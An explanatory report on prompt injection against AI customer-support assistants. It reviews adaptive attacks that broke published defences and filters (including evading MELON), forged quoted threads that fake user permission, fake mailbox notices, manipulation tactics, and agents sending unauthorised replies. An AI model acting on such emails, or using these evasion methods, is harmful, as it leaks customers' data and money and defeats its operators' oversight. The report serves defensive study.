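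TaskTracker, the fourth defence, monitors a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. The software records them after the user's request and again after the email, and a small classifier checks the difference for signs that the email has changed the task. If the employee asks for a draft about a late parcel, an email with an instruction to look up someone else should change the task more than an ordinary complaint would. The method requires access to the activations, which providers of commercial models don't normally give their customers. A company that uses such a model would have to run a second, open model just for this check.

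When all four defences ran together, a single email had to get past every one of them.

### Attacks that change in response to the defence

Eight months after the contest closed, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences, including spotlighting and several classifiers. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output from a model.

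The researchers, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks, in which they tried texts against the defended system, scored the results and used the best ones to write the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrote promising texts and a program kept the most successful. In another, they used each score to train the attacking model. In a third, they used the target model's internal numbers to calculate changes to the text. The researchers also held an online contest in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand.

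The table gives the results of the automated attacks on eight of the defences.

| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so that the model can tell data from instructions | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
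| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

The fixed attacks in a standard benchmark had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate against it.

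The successful texts explain much of this difference. They commonly presented the hostile action as a step the assistant had to complete before finishing the user's task. At the lamp shop, an email might claim that the carrier can't trace order 1182 until the assistant checks another customer's record. Repeating the employee's request doesn't help against this, because the false step appears to serve that request.

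MELON failed for a different reason. It runs the model twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the model makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON attributes the call to the retrieved text and raises an alarm. An attacker who knows this can write the hostile instruction to apply only when the task is not a summary. The model then makes the call only in the first run, so MELON raises no alarm.

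Another defence, Data Sentinel, instructs a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the email. If the model fails to repeat the word, the software treats this as a sign that the model followed instructions in the email instead. Nasr and colleagues found texts that redefined the model's real task while still letting it repeat the word.

### Why fixed tests overstate protection

Developers often build a defence using known attacks and then test it on similar ones, so a good score may show only that the defence recognises those attacks. The attacks on a public list were also written to defeat other systems, whereas a real attacker can study the defence in use and write attacks for it. Nasr and colleagues found that defences supported only by near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break. StackOne's test of its own filter has the same weakness.

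The danger to a small shop may be smaller than the adaptive results suggest. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much computing that would take. When they attacked the classifiers, their program also received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt, which someone emailing the lamp shop would not see. They also warn against ranking the defences by these figures, since the tests differed.

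However, the human entrants did even better despite having less feedback. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while in each scenario at least one human succeeded. Entrants produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting, 178 on prompt sandwiching and 123 on the strictest classifier setting. These counts don't measure how likely any single attempt is to work.

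Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks. A filter could catch bulk mail such as the phishing emails Barracuda reported, which had instructions hidden in HTML. It would have more trouble with a polite message that presents a harmful step as company policy, or with a message that contains no command. Making the filter stricter would also block more emails from honest customers.

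Those false alarms can outnumber the real ones because hostile emails are rare. Suppose a support desk receives 1,000 emails a day and one is an attack. A filter that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest emails will flag about ten honest customers a day and miss about one attack every ten days. More than nine in ten of its alarms will be false. If the software deletes flagged emails, about ten customers a day will get no answer. If it sends them to an employee without involving the assistant, the false alarms will waste only a little time.

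Adding filters reduces missed attacks by less than multiplying their miss rates would imply. If three filters each missed 10% of attacks, and their mistakes were unrelated, only 0.1% of attacks would get past all three. But a message that gets past one filter because it resembles ordinary business mail will often get past the others, and an attacker can revise a text until it passes them all. Nasr and colleagues' attacks still worked against several detectors combined. False alarms also add up, so three filters that each wrongly flag a different 1% of honest mail will together flag 3%.

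### How resistant current models are

Developers have also trained the models themselves to resist injection. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* reported that the company's latest models scored too well on the commonly used tests for those tests to reveal remaining weaknesses. OpenAI therefore trained an automated attacker, also called GPT-Red, to find new weaknesses before release. This addresses one of the criticisms made by Nasr and colleagues, who argue that training against a fixed set of attacks fails, and that earlier research on image recognition achieved meaningful robustness only when training kept generating new attacks.

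According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI's October 2026 figures for the model were 99.99% robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. Robustness is the share of attacks that fail, so about 2.9% of the indirect attacks, which are more relevant to a support desk, succeeded.

The meaning of the 2.9% figure depends on the attacks in the test. VentureBeat noted, in a comparison of the developers' reports, that OpenAI's card for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, covered only attacks on connectors (links to services such as email) that the company already knew about. If OpenAI tested GPT-6 Sol in a similar way, the figure is a fixed-attack result and probably overstates the model's resistance to attacks.

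OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's review of the system card, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, it may resist attacks better in testing than in a real inbox.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July before the GPT-6 Sol figures, includes results for repeated attacks. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes its results on an indirect-injection test by the security firm Gray Swan. A single attempt had a 0.2% chance of success against Opus 5, down from 0.5% against Opus 4.8. According to the card, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5.

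Google promised stronger defences against prompt injection when it announced Gemini 4 Argon, according to ynet's Hebrew news report *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור*, which gives no measurements. The best figures for the model come from Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison launched in late 2026. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* describes the tracker's injection score as the probability of a compromise across 15 different attacks. Most of the results below come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, and the Kimi result comes from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

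| Model | Developer | Where the figure appears | Success within 15 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Opus 5 system card | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Opus 5 system card | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | Opus 5 system card | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Opus 5 system card | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Gray Swan tracker | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | Gray Swan tracker | 2.5% |
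| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | Gray Swan tracker | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | Gray Swan tracker | 94.3% |

The two sets of figures may come from different versions of the test, so the small gap between Opus 5 and the Gemini models means little. The tracker placed Anthropic's models close behind Google's. The large differences within each set are more informative. A company could raise its risk many times over just by switching its support desk to a cheaper or self-hosted model.

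Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls their conclusions. It does work with the developers and built twelve new safety tests with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model still had the worst injection score in the reports.

An earlier Gray Swan contest had more human attackers. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models and that every model failed at least once. Entrants had to make the agent do something harmful without the user noticing. Hiding the attack matters where an employee reviews the drafts. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed the results with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government institutes in Britain and the United States. NIST, the American standards agency, values such contests because they test models against people who are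 developing new attacks.

Models did much worse in tests by other security firms. Cohen and Segal (2026), in *ENT-IPI Bench*, tested eight leading models on 147 hostile scenarios from office work, and each model failed most of them. PromptArmor claims in *FrontierBreach* to have successfully attacked models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, which did so well on the tracker. Both firms sell security services and could have chosen scenarios likely to produce failures. But Dingeto and Leeney's benchmark also produced high failure rates, by exploiting details the user had left open. A model that is very good at refusing orders from strangers can still accept false information from them.

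### The model alone and the finished product

A developer may report a model's resistance to attacks with or without the safeguards in the developer's own products. VentureBeat reports, for example, that attacks on a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. A company that builds its own assistant on a model should check which figure applies to its system.

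Results also depend on the task. In figures from February 2026 reported by VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Neither task closely resembles answering customers' email, so a support desk can't assume either figure applies to its own assistant.

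The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the ones the agent will meet, the true failure rate could be as high as 2.3%, because at that rate there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 129. The sample isn't random, because Anthropic can't include attacks that nobody has invented yet.

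### The arithmetic of trying again

A success rate of 1% sounds low, but sending another email costs almost nothing. If each message has a 1% chance of success, it has a 99% chance of failure. The chance that 100 independent messages all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. In general, for n independent messages that each succeed with probability p,

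P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate per message | 10 messages | 100 messages | 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

The middle row uses the rate for one attack on Opus 5. At that rate, an attacker would need about 350 independent messages for an even chance of success. Reducing the rate from 1% to 0.1% helps a great deal against someone who tries ten times, but a persistent attacker can offset this by sending ten times as many messages.

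Real attempts are not independent, and the measured results differ from the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from late 2025 for a model that has since been replaced. One strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and 100 attempts 63%. For independent attempts, the formula would give 38% for ten and 99% for 100.

The shortfall arises because some targets are much easier than others. Suppose 2% of a support desk's tasks have a weakness that an attack exploits half the time, and the other 98% have none. The average success rate is 1%. But if an attacker picks a task at random and tries it 100 times, the chance of success is only about 2%, because repeating the attack helps only if the task has the weakness. An attacker who can try many kinds of task will find the weak ones sooner.

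If an attacker's first ten emails reveal which wording the assistant ignores, the eleventh has a better chance than the first. An autonomous assistant makes this learning easy, since the attacker can see from its replies within minutes what each change achieved. With a draft-only assistant, an employee may delete a strange draft and write a normal answer, so the attacker can't tell how close the attempt came. Once an email works, the attacker can reuse it, and the next message's chance of success rises from 1% to perhaps 50% or more.

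Attackers can also learn what works on a system other than the target's. Anyone who subscribes to the same help-desk product can test emails on their own account. Zhang and colleagues trained their attacking model on a simplified copy of the target. Attacks developed on a different model may work too. Zou estimates in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15% to 50% of them transfer.

### What rate limits change

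A rate limit restricts how many messages the assistant will process from one sender in a given time. If the lamp shop allows five a day, an attacker needs 20 days to make 100 attempts. The limit doesn't make any single message less likely to succeed, but it slows the attacker's learning and gives employees time to notice that someone keeps sending odd emails. Few honest customers would reach the limit.

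The shop can gain more by combining the limit with a filter. Suppose each hostile email has a 1% chance of success and a 90% chance of setting off an alarm, and otherwise does nothing. After the first alarm, the software sends all further mail from that sender straight to an employee. The chance that the attacker succeeds before setting off the alarm is then

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.90) ≈ 1.1%,

compared with 63% for 100 unrestricted attempts. An imperfect filter becomes much more useful when an alarm ends the sender's access to the assistant instead of blocking just one email.

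A limit on attempts per sender is weak if every email address counts as a separate sender. New addresses are free, and an attacker who uses 100 of them has about a 67% chance of at least one success by the same calculation. The shop therefore has to tie the limit to something that takes money or effort to replace. It could let the assistant handle only messages that match a paid order, and count attempts per customer account. An attacker would then need 100 orders or hijacked accounts to get as many attempts as 100 email addresses would otherwise allow.

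## Messages that give no command: false authorisation and claims for refunds

A customer emails the lamp shop to say that Sam, one of its two employees, agreed last week to refund order 1190 and let her keep the lamp. The shop owes her the money if Sam did agree; otherwise, she is lying to get it. Telling the assistant to ignore instructions in emails doesn't help, because her email only claims that something happened, and the assistant can't answer customers without using the information they give.

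Filters that look for hostile instructions find little in an email that only makes a false claim of permission. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) generated 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. One version claimed that the recipient's assistant already had permission to reply, while the other did not, though it might say that an automated reply would be fine. Two of Meta's injection classifiers were about as accurate as guessing at telling the versions apart. Nothing in the email shows whether the permission is real, since only the recipient could have given it.

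### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian build on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. The theory holds that a flow of information is proper if it fits the norms of its setting, so sharing the same fact can be harmless in one setting and a breach of privacy in another. Each norm has five parameters: who sends the information, who receives it, who it is about, what type of information it is, and the condition under which it may be shared (the transmission principle).

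When the lamp shop gives the carrier Nora's address so that it can deliver her parcel, all five are in order. If the shop gives the address to another customer, the flow is improper, even though only the recipient has changed. If the carrier uses the address to send her advertising, the condition has changed.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same parameters to actions. For a refund, the shop would ask who requested it, who gets the money, whose interests it affects, what exactly the assistant would do, and on whose authority. The customer who mentions Sam answers the last question. If that answer is true, the refund is proper. The theory also covers older attacks. An attacker who imitates a message from the operator gives a false sender, and one who tells the model to disregard its instructions claims an authority they don't have.

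It also explains why a stricter rule would cause trouble. In one of its examples, someone emails to ask for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. An assistant that ignores everything in emails will refuse the refund even when the approval is genuine.

### The argument for "always"

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can avoid both kinds of mistake. Their reasoning runs as follows.

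1. Whether an action is proper depends on facts, such as who asked for it and who approved it.
2. The assistant can verify some of these facts before it acts, but it has to take others from the message.
3. For some actions, an attacker can write a message that looks exactly like an honest one and contradicts nothing the assistant has verified.
4. An assistant that has the same information in both cases will act with the same probability in both.

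Call that probability p. In the dishonest case, acting is the mistake, and it happens with probability p. In the honest case, refusing is the mistake, and it happens with probability 1 − p. Since

p + (1 − p) = 1,

a change of policy only moves mistakes from one case to the other, and at least one of the two error rates is 50% or more. Suppose two customers tell the shop in the same words that a lamp arrived cracked, and one of them is lying. An assistant that grants 90% of such claims will pay the liar 90% of the time and turn away the honest customer 10% of the time.

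The equation leaves out how common liars are and what each mistake costs. If a share q of these messages is false, a wrongful payment costs L and a wrongful refusal costs R, the shop loses less by paying whenever

qL < (1 − q)R.

If one claim in 50 is false, paying is the better policy as long as a wrongful refusal costs the shop more than 1/49 as much as a wrongful payment. This is almost certainly true for a cheap lamp. The shop may therefore be able to treat unavoidable mistakes as an ordinary business expense for refunds, but not for requests such as changing the delivery address on an expensive order.

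An attacker can also describe the request accurately and argue that granting it serves the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that asks the assistant to confirm a meeting because an important client will otherwise leave. Confirming is sensible if the client exists, but the assistant may have no way to check that.

### Forging the user's own words

To test how readily models accept a false authorisation, the researchers set up an email assistant that could send mail, but whose user had asked only for a task such as a summary. An attacking model wrote emails to make the assistant send a reply anyway, and a judging model explained why each failed attempt had not worked. The attacking model and the assistant both used Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each of 150 scenarios, the attacker had three separate runs of up to 15 emails.

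Unrevised emails from the original data set worked in 0.67% of cases, while the revised attacks worked in 96.7%. The attacker's first email was enough in 61.4% of cases. Most often, the attacker invented an earlier message in which the user appeared to let the assistant handle such replies, and quoted it below the new text, as mail programs quote earlier messages in a thread. In one example, the model had identified a plain claim of permission as a prompt injection, but treated the same claim as the user's own statement once it appeared in the quoted thread.

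The researchers then sent the best emails, unchanged, to assistants running on other models. The emails worked 92.6% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% on GPT-5.2 and 63.3% on GPT-5.4. An attacker could therefore prepare such emails on one model and use them against a company that runs another.

Arguments about the user's interests did much worse against Claude Sonnet 4.6, rarely succeeding. They succeeded 79.0% of the time against GPT-5.2, but the attacking model often broke its instructions and also invented consent, so Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't treat that figure as a firm measurement.

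### Whether the evidence supports "always"

As the paper acknowledges, the proof applies only where an honest message and a dishonest one leave the assistant with identical information. It doesn't show that every deployment has such a pair of messages. If a trusted source reveals which claim is true, the problem no longer arises for that claim.

The lamp shop probably can't get rid of every such pair, because nobody there saw the lamp when the customer opened the box. But it can refuse every request for another customer's address without refusing anyone who is entitled to it. The argument partly supports "always" for assistants that decide claims nobody can check, but it doesn't give a company a reason to accept thefts like the ones from Copilot Studio and Agentforce.

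The experiment also supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. The forged threads worked because the assistant accepted forged text as its user's own. A mail server keeps a record of what the user sent, but the assistant had no way to check it. The 96.7% figure therefore measures how easily a model accepts a claim that other software could have checked. The set-up also favoured the attacker, which had access to the assistant's standing instructions. Those instructions told the assistant to send mail directly when appropriate, without drafting it or asking the user first. Any reply counted as a success, even a harmless confirmation.

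In another of the paper's tests, clear limits from the user greatly reduced the number of unauthorised messages. In each of 100 scenarios, a colleague's email combined a task the user had authorised with an unauthorised message to an outsider. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message in 6 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 and GPT-5.2 in 65. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.2 still sent it in 12, and the other two models never did.

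Training a model to resist injection did not help in the one case the researchers tested. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B sent a reply to 54.0% of the emails that claimed permission. A version trained with SecAlign, Meta's method for resisting prompt injection, replied to 88.2%. Both models replied to the neutral emails almost as often, at 49.8% and 85.1%, so most of these replies came from a general tendency to do more than the user asked, and only a few from the false claim.

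OpenAI made a similar forecast in December 2025, writing that prompt injection, like scams, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", according to Fortune (2025). This is a developer's judgement about prompt injection as a whole, and it doesn't depend on the proof.

### Emails that imitate mailbox notices

A false claim about the mail system can mislead an assistant as effectively as one about permission. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, studied emails that imitate automatic notices, such as a warning that the mailbox is full or that messages are stuck in a queue. The email then describes a plausible repair procedure that includes the step the attacker wants, such as forwarding a message to an outside address. The assistant carries out this step to get on with the user's task. Nasr and colleagues had found the same pattern in many of the texts that broke published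 defences.

The paper first appeared in July 2025, and its current version covers newer models. The researchers ran 480 trials with six models and four toolkits for building agents. The attack had four aims: stealing private mail, sending phishing emails, giving the user a false answer, and cluttering or deleting mail. It succeeded in 73.5% of trials overall, with rates ranging from 57.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Four standard attacks that directly tell the assistant what to do succeeded between 4.6% and 8.1% of the time.

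These emails name an action, but their success depends more on the false fact. Removing the imitation notice cut the success rate to 23.1%, while removing the repair procedure cut it only to 40.4%, because some models inferred what the supposed fault required.

Wu and colleagues also attacked 63 existing email applications, using test mailboxes that contained invented bills. They varied the model behind each application and then the mail service, and hijacked every combination, usually within two attempts. They found the applications by searching GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share software, so the sample is weak evidence about commercial help desks. Six of the applications require the user to confirm sensitive operations, and a user who refused would presumably have prevented the theft. The researchers notified 67 vendors, and 22 acknowledged the risk. The reports led to 16 entries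 in the public catalogue of software flaws, but Wu and colleagues withhold the entry numbers because the flaws have not been fixed, so outsiders cannot check them.

Adding warnings to the prompt or marking the email as untrusted barely reduced the success rate. A program that the researchers wrote reduced it to zero in 480 trials. Before the assistant acts on a claim about the mailbox, such as that it is full, the program logs in to the mail server and checks whether the claim is true. It then checks whether the proposed action and recipient fit the user's task, because a full mailbox doesn't justify sending its contents to a stranger. The same group designed the attack and the defence, so others should test the defence with attacks written to get around it. A support desk could avoid most of the problem more simply by not letting the assistant repair mailboxes, which it doesn't need to do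 to answer customers.

### Checking a claim against other records

Some agents check facts without special software. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants that had access to a user's files, mail and the web. Its 120 scenarios covered five lines of work, with hostile content planted in instruction files, emails or web pages. When all the models ran on the same agent software, the email attacks succeeded in 45% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 75% against GPT-5.1, and at rates in between against three other models.

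The researchers' failed attempts are more useful to a support desk than these rates. In a finance scenario, they sent an email that seemed to come from the team's treasurer and requested a change to payment settings. The agent compared the new values with five other sources, which all matched each other, and flagged the email as likely fraud. Adding a file with the false values also failed, because the file didn't match the other sources. The attack worked only after the researchers had put a false bank routing number in five places, including meeting notes that presented it as a planned change. A stranger who can only send email couldn't have edited those notes, so the successful attack required more access than most attackers have.

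The agents also rejected requests from unknown addresses, however the sender phrased them. This is workable for a personal assistant, since most people allowed to give it tasks are colleagues its user knows, but a support desk can't do the same because it has to answer people it has never heard from.

Comparing a claim with other records suits a support desk much better, provided that the customer could not have written those records. Tickets that agree may not be independent evidence, because an attacker can send three emails from three addresses that all mention Sam's generous refund policy. The delivery note and the fields of a contact form are no better, because the customer can write those too.

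Agents may also fail to check a claim that doesn't sound like a request. Wei and colleagues compared three web pages with the same design, each containing a false alert. Two contained instructions to update a record, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked these alerts against other sources and objected. The third only stated that two records didn't match, and the agent put this false finding into a report for a vice-president without checking anything. Wei and colleagues conclude that commands, unlike statements, trigger the model's defences. Three pages are too few to establish that, and one of the two pages with commands also contradicted itself, which gave the agent another reason for doubt. But the result is a warning for support desks, because customers mostly write statements.

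### Customers who want something undeserved

The attacker may also be a real customer who wants a refund or an upgrade that the company's rules don't allow. Zhang's December 2025 benchmark tested such attempts with 100 scripts for ten kinds of service, including an airline, a hotel, a bank and a shopping hotline. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored each reply from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a success for the customer.

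Zhang used a statistical model to adjust for differences between the services and the judges. The estimated success rate was 26.5% against DeepSeek v3.2, 22.5% against GPT-5, 14.0% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% against GPT-4o and 6.5% against Claude Opus 4.1. The rate was higher against GPT-5 than against GPT-4o, an older model from the same developer. The customer's tactic also affected the success rate.

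| Tactic | What the customer does | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Payload splitting | Divides the request into harmless-looking parts for the assistant to combine | 26.2% |
| Adversarial suffix | Ends the message with pressure or with conditions meant to override the rules | 19.3% |
| Role play | Gives the assistant a different role with fewer rules | 12.3% |
| Obfuscation | Disguises the request with encoding or odd formatting | 12.3% |
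| Instruction manipulation | Tells the assistant to drop its earlier instructions | 10.2% |

The open command to drop the rules worked least often. Success rates varied even more between services. About 56% of attempts succeeded against the airline and 28% against the hotel, but 2% to 6% succeeded against the health portal, the housing service and the second-hand marketplace. The rate for the shopping hotline, the service most like the lamp shop, was between 13% and 17%.

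With only 100 scripts for ten services, a few unusually good scripts could account for much of the airline's result. The benchmark has no tools, so a success means only that the assistant agreed to something in writing, not that anyone received money. Zhang scored only the first reply, but a real customer can write back. This should matter most for payload splitting, because the customer can spread the parts over several emails. Both judges were also among the models tested.

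### A trip for $0

Tenable's Copilot Studio test, mentioned earlier, shows what can happen when the assistant can act on such a request. Tenable built an AI agent for an invented travel company and let it change bookings so that customers could move their dates or add guests. The tool it used to make these changes could edit every field of the booking record, including the price. A prompt injection made the agent change the price from $1,000 to $0.

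The data were invented, and a real company might have noticed the missing payment before departure. But this design mistake is easy to make, because "edit a booking" sounds like a single permission. Under contextual integrity, the customer is the proper source for the travel date but never for the price. Tenable advises companies to limit an agent's write access to particular fields, even if they have to split up their data.

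The agent's lookup tool had a similar fault. Tenable had chosen a function that fetches one reservation at a time, expecting this to limit each customer to one booking. When the researchers asked for reservations 23 to 25, the agent called the function three times and returned the card details for all three. Limiting the number of records per call doesn't verify that they belong to the customer asking for them.

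### What human agents already face

Customers lied to get refunds long before companies used language models. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* compares an AI agent to a human support agent who can give out refunds and gift cards while outsiders try to mislead them. OpenAI concludes that a business must limit what either kind of agent can do. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls OpenAI's broader comparison between prompt injection and scams misleading.

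To separate ordinary fraud from weaknesses particular to the assistant, a shop can ask whether the same message would fool a careful employee with the same records open. A customer who falsely reports a cracked lamp and attaches a convincing photo could fool either the employee or the assistant. This is ordinary fraud, and the shop can use the controls it already has, such as asking for the lamp back or noticing that one customer reports a broken lamp every month.

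A careful employee wouldn't set the price of a trip to $0 because a customer asked, or forward private mail to repair a queue. Sam would know that he never wrote the message in the forged thread, and his colleague could ask him whether he had. These attacks depend on weaknesses of the model and its tools. Controls against dishonest customers may not catch them, because the sender may not be a customer and may want data instead of a refund.

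The assistant also makes ordinary fraud easier to repeat on a large scale. A story that fools one employee may fail with the next, and employees warn each other about a customer who keeps trying. Every conversation with the assistant uses the same model and instructions, so a story that works once is likely to work again until someone changes the model or the instructions. Fraudsters can also share the story with each other, much as they can share an injected instruction.

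### Facts that must come from the company's records

The shop can deal with many false claims by deciding in advance which facts it will never take from an email. The email may identify a record, for instance by giving an order number, but the shop's software has to fetch the record's contents.

| What the customer may claim | Where the shop can check it |
|---|---|
| The order is hers | The order record, with proof of identity such as a login to her account |
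| The parcel is late | The carrier's tracking data |
| She paid a certain price | The payment record |
| She has not yet had a refund | The payment record |
| The rules allow an exception | The shop's current refund policy |
| Sam promised a refund | The shop's own log of the replies it has sent |
| The lamp arrived cracked | No record |

The log of sent replies has to come from the mail server or the help desk, because a customer can alter the thread quoted in their email. If Sam made the promise by telephone and didn't record it, the assistant should leave the question to him. The same records can supply the figures for refund rules that the shop enforces in code.

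The wording of the draft also matters. Before anyone has checked, the assistant can write "you mention that Sam agreed to a refund", but "as Sam agreed" would turn the customer's claim into the shop's own statement. The customer could then quote the shop's genuine reply in her next email as evidence of the agreement.

For the cracked lamp, the shop has to decide how much proof to require. It can ask for a photo, which a dishonest customer may fake, or for the lamp itself, which costs postage and annoys honest customers. It can also pay small claims without proof and count how many each account makes.

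## What the employee who approves a draft can catch

Company records can show whether the shop has already refunded order 1190. But when an assistant can only draft replies, the last check before a customer gets an answer is an employee reading the draft. The employee can easily catch some errors this way but will rarely catch others.

The employee can notice a strange tone caused by an injected sentence, but if the sentence makes the assistant give another customer's address instead of Nora's, the employee has no reason to check it because it looks like an ordinary address.

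| Error in the reply | What the employee sees | What would reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| Odd wording | The wording | Reading the draft |
| A link to a thief's website | The link, or only its label | The full web address |
| A blind copy to an outsider | Nothing, if the screen doesn't show that field | A list of all recipients |
| Another customer's address | A normal address | The order record it came from |
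| A false statement about refunds | A normal sentence | The shop's current policy |
| A missing condition or warning | Nothing | The article the draft should have followed |

The problem in the last row is also known in medicine. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, notes that omissions may be especially hard to find because the reader has to notice that something is missing. More encouragingly, it reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. However, people who correct such notes find errors all the time, which probably keeps them alert, while a support employee may go weeks without seeing a hostile draft.

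### An approval request built from the action's actual values

The same problem arises when an assistant asks for permission to act. If the assistant writes the request itself, an attacker who has influenced the action can also influence how the request describes it.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent adds a blind copy to an attacker's address, and its approval request describes everything except the copy. The paper compares this request with a "trusted card", which separate software generates from the actual values of the pending action. The card lists both recipients.

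Fifteen language models acting as approvers caught 30% of the attacks in a set of 23 when they read only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw the card. All 15 approved the blind copy from the description and refused it from the card. This matters to companies that let a model approve an agent's actions, but it doesn't show what an employee would notice.

The card follows several rules:

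- Its title names every recipient, account, web address and file path the action would affect, and it warns about a recipient the user has never written to before.
- It shows each value in a form that keeps different actions from looking the same.
- It makes invisible characters visible and shortens long values with a warning, so an attacker can't push the harmful part off the screen.
- It puts the agent's own explanation in a closed box with the label "untrusted".

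After approval, the software carries out the action it has stored and refuses any different values the agent submits. Many agent frameworks lack this safeguard. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test for it in eight approval mechanisms. In four of them, another program or a stored history could change the action after approval.

With the card, the models also refused 16% of harmless requests, compared with none when they had only the description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test emails, which contained placeholder text that looked suspicious on the card. Without those cases, the figure would be about 2%. The researchers wrote the attacks and designed the card themselves, so a test by others could find weaknesses they missed.

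They also simulated human approvers. Those who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was on the screen let 54% of attacks through, with or without the card's other information. Removing the explanation cut this to 5%. The result follows largely from how these approvers were assumed to behave, but it is a good reason for a help desk to leave out the assistant's explanation of its own draft.

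A card would show the lamp shop's employee a blind copy at once. It would help less with the wrong address, because it would show the reply's text but not whose address the text contains. The shop's software could add the order number and customer name for each fact it fetched, and mark any that don't match the sender. For a statement about refunds, it could show the relevant policy passage next to the draft.

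### How often people accept a suggestion

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's *Generative AI at Work* (2023) followed 5,172 customer-support agents, some of whom received suggested replies from an AI tool. On average, agents with the tool adopted 38% of its suggestions, and the middle half ranged from 23% to 50%. The 38% includes replies that agents typed themselves but that closely matched a suggestion, so it is not the share sent unchanged.

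Over the following months, adoption rose as fast among the most skilled agents as among the others, although the tool did little to improve the skilled agents' productivity and slightly lowered the quality of their work by some measures. The researchers suggest that these agents may have relied on the tool too much, since accepting an adequate suggestion is easier than writing a better reply.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba that gave 2,895 randomly chosen support agents an assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents could send a suggestion with one click, copy and edit it, or ignore it. Averaged over agents and days, they sent suggestions unchanged in 21.9% of chats and edited them first in 7.0%, so when they used a suggestion, they left it unchanged about three-quarters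 of the time. Over the four weeks of the experiment, the share sent unchanged grew, while the share edited stayed about the same.

These figures don't show that the agents were careless, because a correct suggestion needs no editing. Agents also used the assistant less when they were handling more chats at once, which doesn't fit the idea that busy people send suggestions without checking them. But Alibaba's suggestions appeared in a separate box that agents could ignore. Zendesk's drafts replace the box where the employee would type, so they may take more effort to ignore.

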